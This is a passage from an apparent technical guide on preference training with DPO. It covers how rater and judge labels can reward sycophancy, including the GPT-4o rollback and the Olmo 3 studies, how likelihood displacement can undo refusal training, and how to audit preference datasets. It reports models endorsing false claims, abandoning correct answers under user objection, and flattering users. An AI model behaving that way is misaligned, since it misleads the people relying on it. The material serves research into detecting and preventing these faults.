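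Lyu and Rahmani started with 481 pairs. They dropped 11 with tied verdicts and five that included an answer no rule covered, leaving 465. In 373 of these, a helpful answer beat an unjustified refusal, and in 90 a justified refusal beat a harmful answer. They trained Gemma-4-12B-it on the pairs with DPO, repeating the run with five random seeds. On average, the trained models refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts. Lyu and Rahmani don't report comparable figures for the model before training, so these rates don't show whether the training helped.

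A comparison with an LLM judge is more informative. The same Llama model had judged the answers directly, with the rules described in its instructions. Of the 443 pairs for which it preferred one answer, it reversed the rule-based label in 93 (21%). After training on the rule-based labels, 40.5% of harmless prompts were refused, compared with 45.6% after training on the judge's labels, with almost no difference on toxic prompts. So it matters whether an LLM applies the rules itself or only supplies the attributes. However, the rule-based method selected the pairs, which may have favoured it. About two thirds of the answers to harmless prompts also reached the 200-token limit, so a lower refusal rate does not show that the answers were useful.

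A recorded derivation allows anyone to check that a label follows from the attributes and rules, but not that the attributes are true. The third row of the table shows a wrong label with a valid derivation. Such an error is realistic. Six people annotated 200 prompts, and in 43 of the 182 usable cases the LLM had recorded a request for steps where they saw none. There were no disagreements in the other direction. The LLM also recorded an educational framing in 36 cases where they saw none. Nobody checked the attributes of the answers.

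The derivation also cannot show that the rules are good or that an answer is safe. The attribute for substantive information does not distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so an answer that gave ten times the safe dose of ibuprofen could get the same verdict as the correct one.

Some labels may be missing because the LLM would not do the task. For 8 of the 200 prompts, it wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the attributes. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marks as harmful requests about self-harm.

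## When do consistent labels teach unwanted behaviour?

Training can still go wrong in two ways after a developer has removed every contradiction from a dataset and recorded the content policy behind each label. Raters may share a preference for something bad, such as answers that agree with a user who is mistaken. Even with correct labels, DPO may also make both answers in a pair less probable and a third, worse answer more probable.

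### Early evidence that raters reward agreement

Sycophancy includes flattery, endorsing a false claim, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer.

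"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human labels could be a cause of sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 24 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human label correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

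No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. At β = 0.1, even a 56:44 split in favour of agreement would multiply the odds of the agreeing answer by about 11 after full DPO training.

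Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the reward model behind Claude 2 favoured agreement. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The endorsements beat a bare correction 95% of the time. They usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions they still won 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. (The endorsements were unusually persuasive, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model.)

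Optimising answers against this reward model had mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy became less common when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, but two kinds became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Neither procedure was DPO. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed.

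### When a shared preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when labels like these make a model more sycophantic. When the user states something false in a prompt, some possible answers agree and others correct the user. Each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer has log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the average of these log-odds is positive, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement, and light optimisation then makes agreement more common.

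Because the average is over log-odds, a few comparisons that agreement almost always loses can outweigh many that it wins narrowly. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons and 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so correction gets a slightly higher reward. The size of the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's rate of agreement, so a model that almost always corrects the user will hardly change.

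This theory starts from the same objective as DPO, so it also describes ideal DPO training, but the experiments used reward models rather than DPO. For each prompt containing a user's error, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

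### Agreeing with users who are right

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives their results in percent. The gap is the share of pairs in which raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less. Chatbot Arena is the former name of LMArena.

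| Dataset | More agreeable answer chosen | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer chosen | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF's raters preferred agreement much more strongly when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral one, which weakens the case that they simply like flattery. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement even with invalid moral claims. They were judging answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they do this. The datasets also differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of them.

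LLM judges can introduce a similar preference through their instructions. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and asked a model to write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each set of criteria, the researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against a judge that used it.

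Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The training did not use DPO, but a judge given the same instructions could also label preference pairs, and those labels might be perfectly consistent.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

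Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. If users' ratings favour agreement, asking similar users whether they like the new model won't reveal the problem.

The ratings were of single answers rather than pairs, and they were used in reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The episode is therefore evidence of what behaviour users may reward, but it provides little evidence of how strongly DPO would amplify that behaviour.

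### Does DPO itself make models sycophantic?

Two recent studies measured sycophancy before and after preference training, with seemingly different results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three benchmarks to three open models. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO, and SmolLM3 with a related method. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

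*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in Olmo 3 7B. The test used 1,000 factual questions that the model could answer correctly. When the user objected, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

In the closest test by Yang and colleagues, sycophancy rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations, whereas Blank and colleagues used one short objection. A model that already gives in to strong pressure has less room to get worse, which may explain part of the difference. In both studies, Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy.

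Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase in Olmo 3's sycophancy to pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

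DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs made the model more sycophantic, even though the labels penalised visible sycophancy. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to an objection. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two models that generated the answers.

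### How both answers can become less probable

The DPO loss can fall even while both the preferred and the rejected answer become less probable. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, other answers must then become more probable.

Suppose a user asks for help forging a prescription, and the possible answers are "No", "Never" and "Yes". Raters reasonably prefer the plain "No" to the harsher "Never". A toy model gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(b + hn), where b is a fixed number for each answer, n measures how negative the answer is (1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes"), and h is the only value training can change.

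Training has to lower h to widen the gap between "No" and "Never", because "Never" has the larger n. Lowering h by 1 multiplies the weight of "No" by e⁻¹ and that of "Never" by e⁻², but that of "Yes" by e. The table shows the resulting weights for β = 0.1, rescaled to add up to 1.

| Change in h | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.69 |
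| −1 | 41% | 8% | 51% | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| −2 | 10% | 0.7% | 89% | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The margin and loss improve at each step, but the model ends up agreeing to help about nine times out of ten. It has learned to be less negative, which is the only difference it can represent between the two answers.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability. This displacement can be harmless. For example, if the label in the toy model had favoured "No" over "Yes", raising h by 1 would have lowered "No" from 60% to 42%, but "Never" would have risen to 57% and "Yes" would have fallen to 1%.

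A similar effect occurs in real language models, which have many more adjustable weights. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. They explain this using the vector that a model stores for each token. A training step raises the probability of other tokens according to how well their vectors match the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of that shared meaning, and the remainder may point toward an opposite answer.

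The KL term in DPO's original objective ought to limit such shifts, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) proves that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes in probability only for answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solution to that objective gives every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability.

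### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. They always labelled a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. They then trained the model with DPO solely to make it refuse.

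Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. This happened even though no label favoured compliance over refusal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, as in the toy example, and much of the probability those refusals lost went to harmful answers.

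To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. At each position in an answer, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these lists over the chosen answer and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If H⁺ = (2, 1) and H⁻ = (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If H⁻ = (−1, 2), it is 0 − 5 = −5. A higher score means that the model represents the answers as more similar and that displacement is likelier.

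Computing the scores takes one pass through the dataset and no training. On subsets of UltraFeedback, the chosen answers' log-probability fell more where scores were higher, and it rose for the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version for filtering.

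Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals. It also raised the refusal rate more than training on all the data with an SFT term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. The pairs that the filter removed tended to contain two refusals or two harmful answers, so for safety data a developer might get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer.

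### Alternatives to filtering

A pair that causes displacement may still contain a good answer. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MixDPO, which applies DPO to pairs with clearly different quality ratings, then applies SFT to the chosen answers of the remaining, more difficult pairs. With UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs went to SFT. SFT directly raises the chosen answer's probability, so it avoids displacement for those pairs.

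MixDPO beat ordinary DPO on three chat benchmarks, but these did not test whether it preserves refusals. It also selects pairs by rating rather than similarity. Equally good answers may have little in common, and similar answers, such as two refusals, may have very different ratings.

Pipano and colleagues instead changed the loss. Their SquaredPO divides β by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its reference probability, separately for each answer. If the chosen answer becomes half as probable, its β doubles, which counteracts a further fall in its probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

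Neither method fully solves displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair also changes the probability of similar answers in other pairs, so checking each pair separately may miss some displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both chosen and rejected answers became less probable on test data too. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

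### Telling the causes apart

The usual training logs can look equally good whether raters shared a bad preference or training made a good answer less likely. The average implicit reward of the chosen answers is more useful for telling these cases apart, if the developer logs it separately from the margin. The table lists what to expect in clear cases.

| Check | Raters preferred the wrong thing | Likelihood displacement |
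|---|---|---|
| Loss, margin and reward accuracy | Improve | Improve |
| Implicit reward of chosen answers | May rise or fall | Falls below zero |
| Chosen answers in the data | Often have the fault | Mostly lack the fault |
| New answers to training prompts | Resemble the chosen answers, fault included | Differ from both answers in the pair |

A negative implicit reward for chosen answers is common in DPO and often harmless, so it is a reason to read the model's answers but doesn't prove damage. An average over the whole dataset can also hide displacement in one group of pairs. Someone training a model to refuse should separately track pairs in which both answers are refusals, and compare the model's answers to the same unsafe prompts before and after training.

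Reading the outputs is necessary even when the training logs look normal. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a DPO run meant to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions about as often as human advisers did. The training statistics showed that the model was optimising its objective, but it still did not endorse actions at the target rate on open-ended advice questions.

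The Olmo 3 result doesn't fit neatly into either column, because the chosen answers showed no sycophancy and the behaviour appeared in a kind of conversation that the data hardly covered. In such cases, a developer can run SFT on the chosen answers alone and compare the result with DPO. If the behaviour is about as strong after SFT, the chosen answers are enough to produce it. If it is much weaker, as it was for Olmo 3, the contrast with the rejected answers is a more likely cause, and reading the chosen answers more closely may not reveal the problem.

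## How can a preference dataset be audited before training?

Many of the faults described so far leave traces in the data that a developer can look for before training. The table lists the main checks, roughly in order of the effort they take. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort, because their results show where the others would be most useful.

| Check | Main cost | Detects | Misses |
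|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records of origin | Some reading and counting | Outdated content policies, one model writing all the winners | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Search for duplicates | Minutes of computing | Opposite labels on the same pair, test prompts in the training data | Conflicts between differently worded prompts |
| Predict labels from length, style or answers alone | A few small classifiers | Shortcuts that someone thought to measure | Whether the favoured feature deserved to win |
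| Compare each label with those on similar prompts | GPU hours, then a judge | Labels that clash with their neighbours | Errors that all the neighbours share |
| Repeat judgments with the answers swapped | Two or three judge calls per pair | Position bias | Any bias that doesn't depend on order |
| Discover features automatically | Tens of thousands of LLM calls | Preferences that nobody expected | Features that are hard to name |
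| Relabel a sample blind | Hours of skilled human work | Wrong or outdated labels | Rare faults, and biases that the new raters share |

### Origins and duplicates

For every pair, a developer should know which model wrote each answer, who or what chose the winner, when and under which content policy the choice was made, and which answer the rater saw first. The developer can then count wins by model and by position. If one model's answers always win, any of that model's mannerisms can predict the label. If the answer shown first wins 60% of the time, position affected the labels.

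An audit needs to check the judge together with the models that wrote the answers, because LLM judges may favour related models. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

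It also helps to know why the data was collected. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large set of scanned documents, traces all five problems it found to one cause: machine-learning researchers reused documents originally collected as evidence for lawsuits without cleaning the data.

To find duplicates, a program can convert all text to lower case, remove extra spaces, and match pairs regardless of which answer comes first. Duplicates with the same winner make that preference count twice in training. If the winners are opposite, the cause may be a mistake, an honest disagreement or a difference in context, and records of where the labels came from may show which.

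The same search finds prompts that occur in both the training and the test data. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical guide, recommends splitting a dataset by prompt or conversation so that closely related pairs can't end up in both sets. Otherwise, the classifiers in the next check could score well just by memorizing prompts.

### Predicting the label from too little

If a classifier can predict the winner without the information that should decide it, DPO may learn to do the same. A developer can train one classifier on the difference in length alone, another on counts of stylistic features such as bullet points and bold text, and a third on the two answers without the prompt. Each needs testing on new prompts, both overall and within each domain. (For one yes-or-no feature, the formula for a one-feature classifier gives the accuracy directly.)

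On LMArena, votes can be predicted almost as well from the answers alone as from the answers and the prompt together. Movva and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the two answers. It reached an AUC of 0.712, while a fine-tuned reward model that was also given the prompt reached 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the classifier reached 0.647 and the reward model 0.789.

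Raters may have considered the question even if a model predicts their choices well without the prompt, because an answer often repeats what the user asked for. A reward model is also a stronger learner than a linear classifier, so it is fairer to compare classifiers of the same kind with and without the prompt. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, adding the prompt raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.722. On HH-RLHF, letting the classifier combine features of the prompt with features of the answers raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

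Another test is to scramble the words. If a classifier still predicts the winner, it must be relying on something other than the meaning of the text, such as vocabulary or length. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this and other tests on human judgments of stories, jokes, academic papers and other writing. They checked the tests by planting artefacts in the data, and the tests found all of them. One was a footnote mark added to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones. In a preference dataset, a mark with those rates would predict the winner with 70% accuracy.

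Programs that count features also make mistakes, so someone should read a sample of what they find. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) describes a search for dialect features in the prompts of the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 preference data. Of eight matches checked, at most two were really dialect, and the others included stock phrases such as "or not".

### Labels that clash with their neighbours

Two prompts can call for the same kind of answer without sharing many words. To find contradictory labels on such prompts, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, measure how each label fits with the labels around it. For each pair in HH-RLHF, they find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then estimates the probability of the recorded label with and without one of these neighbours as an example:

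influence = log P(label | neighbour, pair) − log P(label | pair)

If the example lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, the influence is ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.1. Song and colleagues average this over the 15 neighbours and flag pairs whose average is extreme for their neighbourhood. A very low average means the label conflicts with labels on similar prompts. A very high average usually means that the model gave the label a low probability at first and that the examples raised it only partway towards 1.

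Scoring all 160,800 training pairs took 9.7 hours of GPU time. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each of about 8,500 flagged pairs with its most contradictory neighbour. It found the flagged pair at fault in 32.4% of cases, versus 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs.

The flagged pairs are therefore a good place to look for errors, but most errors are outside the flagged set. If 14.9% of the whole dataset is faulty by Gemini's standard, the flagged set contains only about 2,750 of about 24,000 faulty pairs.

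The number of errors also depends on the judge. In a similar audit of the test data, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but models from two other companies both agreed on only 38 of these. All three models gave the same verdict on 48% of the pairs. Because HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, contradictory labels on neighbouring pairs may both be correct.

Song and colleagues also tracked the confirmed errors during DPO on the whole dataset. The model gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors. So the confirmed errors conflict with the rest of the data, but labels that reflect a sincere minority opinion would too.

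### Swapping the answers

An LLM judge with position bias tends to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small judges on 1,120 pairs in both orders. Verdicts were inconsistent for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3 4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B.

When a judge changes its verdict after two responses are swapped, the cause may not be their position. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that judges sometimes changed their verdicts when given an identical comparison again, even at a sampling temperature of zero. A swap test therefore needs a baseline that repeats each comparison in the same order. If 180 of 1,000 verdicts change after a swap and 60 change on a repeat, position explains roughly 120 of the changes.

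The direction of the changes can also reveal a position bias, because random changes should favour both positions equally. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of text summaries in which the order affected the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders in 794 of 908 such cases, and the first in both orders only once. DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the second in both orders in 68 of 142 cases, and the first in 38.

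*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's rate of inconsistency depends partly on how close the two answers in each pair are, so a judge may look unreliable mainly because the dataset contains many close pairs. A consistent judge can also be badly biased. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer will get a perfect score on a swap test, which checks whether its choice stays the same when the order of the answers is reversed.

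### Relabelling a sample blind

The only direct way to test whether labels fit the current content policy is to have people label the answers again under that policy. The new raters shouldn't see the old labels, the names of the models that wrote the answers, or the results of earlier checks. They should see the answers in random order and be able to say that neither is better, or that the choice depends on something missing from the prompt.

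At least two new raters should label each pair, because some disagreement is normal. Suppose that on 200 random pairs the new raters agree with each other 85% of the time but with the old labels only 70% of the time. The difference suggests the old labels have a problem beyond ordinary disagreement. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on the 70% is about 6 points.

The sample should include random pairs as well as suspicious ones, since suspicious pairs alone give no estimate of the overall error rate. In the audit of scanned documents, automatic methods estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, but human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of pages. The automatic methods caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The full human review took seven annotators about two years, so there is good reason to relabel only a sample.

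A small sample can miss a rare fault. If none of 200 random pairs breaks a rule, the true violation rate could still be about 1.5%, or 2,400 pairs in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. An LLM judge could relabel far more pairs, but it may keep applying its built-in standard of safety, as Alloula and colleagues found. If the dataset records how each label was derived, reviewers can also check the attributes behind it.

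### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 random pairs and finds that the longer answer wins 640 of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1000) ≈ 0.03

so the longer answer wins 64% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. Chance alone can't plausibly explain this. The developer then divides the pairs by domain.

| Prompts | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
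| Advice | 500 | 380 | 76% ± 4 |
| Coding | 300 | 190 | 63% ± 5 |
| Risky requests | 200 | 70 | 35% ± 7 |

For risky requests, the shorter answer is usually the preferred one, perhaps because refusals are short. A classifier that picks the longer answer for advice and coding, and the shorter one for risky requests, matches the label on 700 pairs instead of 640.

(A developer who tests many features in many domains will find some differences by chance. With 20 features and three domains there are 60 tests, and about three will pass the usual 5% threshold even if no feature matters. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.)

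Longer answers may also win because they are more often correct. To find out, the developer has someone grade every answer for correctness without seeing the labels. The next table divides the same 1,000 pairs by correctness and by length, again with a word-count ratio of 1.5 as the cutoff for "markedly different". Each cell shows how often the longer answer won.

| Correctness | Similar length | Markedly different length |
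|---|---|---|
| Longer answer more correct | 70 of 80 (88%) | 200 of 220 (91%) |
| Equally correct | 128 of 250 (51%) | 222 of 350 (63%) |
| Shorter answer more correct | 12 of 70 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| All pairs | 210 of 400 (53%) | 430 of 600 (72%) |

Raters valued correctness, since in pairs of similar length where one answer was more correct, that answer won 85% of the time. In equally correct pairs of markedly different lengths, the longer answer won 63% of the time, plus or minus 5 points. This is a better estimate of the preference for length than the 72% for all pairs, which was too high because the longer answer was more correct in 220 pairs and less correct in only 30.

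Even the 63% doesn't prove that the labels are faulty, because answers with the same grade for correctness can differ in completeness, and Hu and colleagues found that people prefer detailed answers even when the lengths are matched. For stronger evidence, the developer could take some of the long winning answers, cut only the words that add nothing, and ask raters to compare the two versions blind. If raters still prefer the longer version, they are rewarding length itself.

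The result affects the choice of repair, because a correction for length would also penalise useful detail.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

Tables like this one soon have cells with too few pairs for a precise estimate. The share in the cell with 30 pairs has a margin of error of 16 points. Such tables also cover only the features someone thought to measure. What's In My Human Feedback? (WIMHF), a method Movva and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, finds features automatically and uses regression to hold length constant.

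They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, and randomised which answer in each pair was labelled A. They then used an embedding model to turn each answer into 1,536 numbers and subtracted B's numbers from A's.

These differences are the input to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each input from a few features. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does. The autoencoder doesn't use the labels, so this step shows what a dataset could measure, not what the raters preferred.

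Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference between the answers in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". It writes five candidate descriptions per feature, each from different examples. To test each description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Testing 32 features takes 48,000 judgments per dataset. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.

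Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects the label:

P(A wins) = σ(a + b · z + g · d)

Here z is the value of the feature, d is the difference in word count, and the regression fits a, b and g. Because d is in the equation, b measures the effect of the feature at a given difference in length. Movva and colleagues report the effect as the change in A's win rate when A, rather than B, has more of the feature.

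On LMArena, the effect of refusing is −31 points, which means that refusals still win roughly a third of the time against answers that don't refuse. Because the order of the answers is random, the effect equals the share of these comparisons that refusals win, p, minus the share they lose, 1 − p. Solving p − (1 − p) = −0.31 gives p ≈ 0.345.

The features predict labels fairly well. Across five datasets, a classifier that used only these features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. On LMArena, the classifier achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

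Two other tests suggest that the features are meaningful. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used these explanations. An LLM judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted labels and found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

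### Opposite preferences in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. The table gives one strong or typical preference from each, with length held constant. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, and PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
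| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tülu 3 | Gives a short, minimal answer | −34 |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features can't be compared directly. Movva and colleagues therefore chose some general features and used GPT-5 mini to detect them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which was the feature PRISM's annotators disliked most. A developer who mixes these datasets may be adding contradictory labels without knowing it.

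Raters within one dataset can also differ. On average, annotators in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to prose, but an estimated 18% preferred prose.

The preference against refusals on LMArena was also a safety problem. In the pairs that showed the largest difference in refusal, one answer usually refused a toxic or sexual request and the other fulfilled it, and voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that fulfilled it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest difference and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same.

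This is good evidence that WIMHF found pairs that led the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. But the test did not involve DPO, and the retrained model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing the labels also means choosing a content policy, since voters who wanted sexual fiction had not necessarily made a mistake.

### Turning preferences into written principles

Another approach is to ask a language model to explain the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for compressing a preference dataset into a "constitution", a short list of principles such as "select the more polite output". An LLM first reads individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain each label. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. An LLM then applies each of these to many pairs, and the final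 list contains those that most often agree with the labels. By default, the method excludes any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs.

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles. Where it applied, a principle favouring answers with a numbered list matched the label in 73% of AlpacaEval pairs, 62% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 72% of PRISM pairs. A principle favouring overly long answers matched the label in 52%, 57% and 58%, respectively. These figures don't control for length, so the two preferences may overlap.

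Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, using the top ten features from each method on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the label, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers and for formatting, and its principles tended to be more general. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its ten principles and only four of WIMHF's ten features were significant when both sets were in the same regression. A developer could therefore learn something from using both methods.

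A list of principles can also be less precise than it looks, because the resulting labels depend on how it is applied. Suppose two principles favour answer A because it is shorter and more polite, and a third favours B because it is correct. A majority vote picks A, while an LLM that reads the whole list may give correctness the most weight and pick B. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Different LLMs applying the same principle to the same pair also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of one model.

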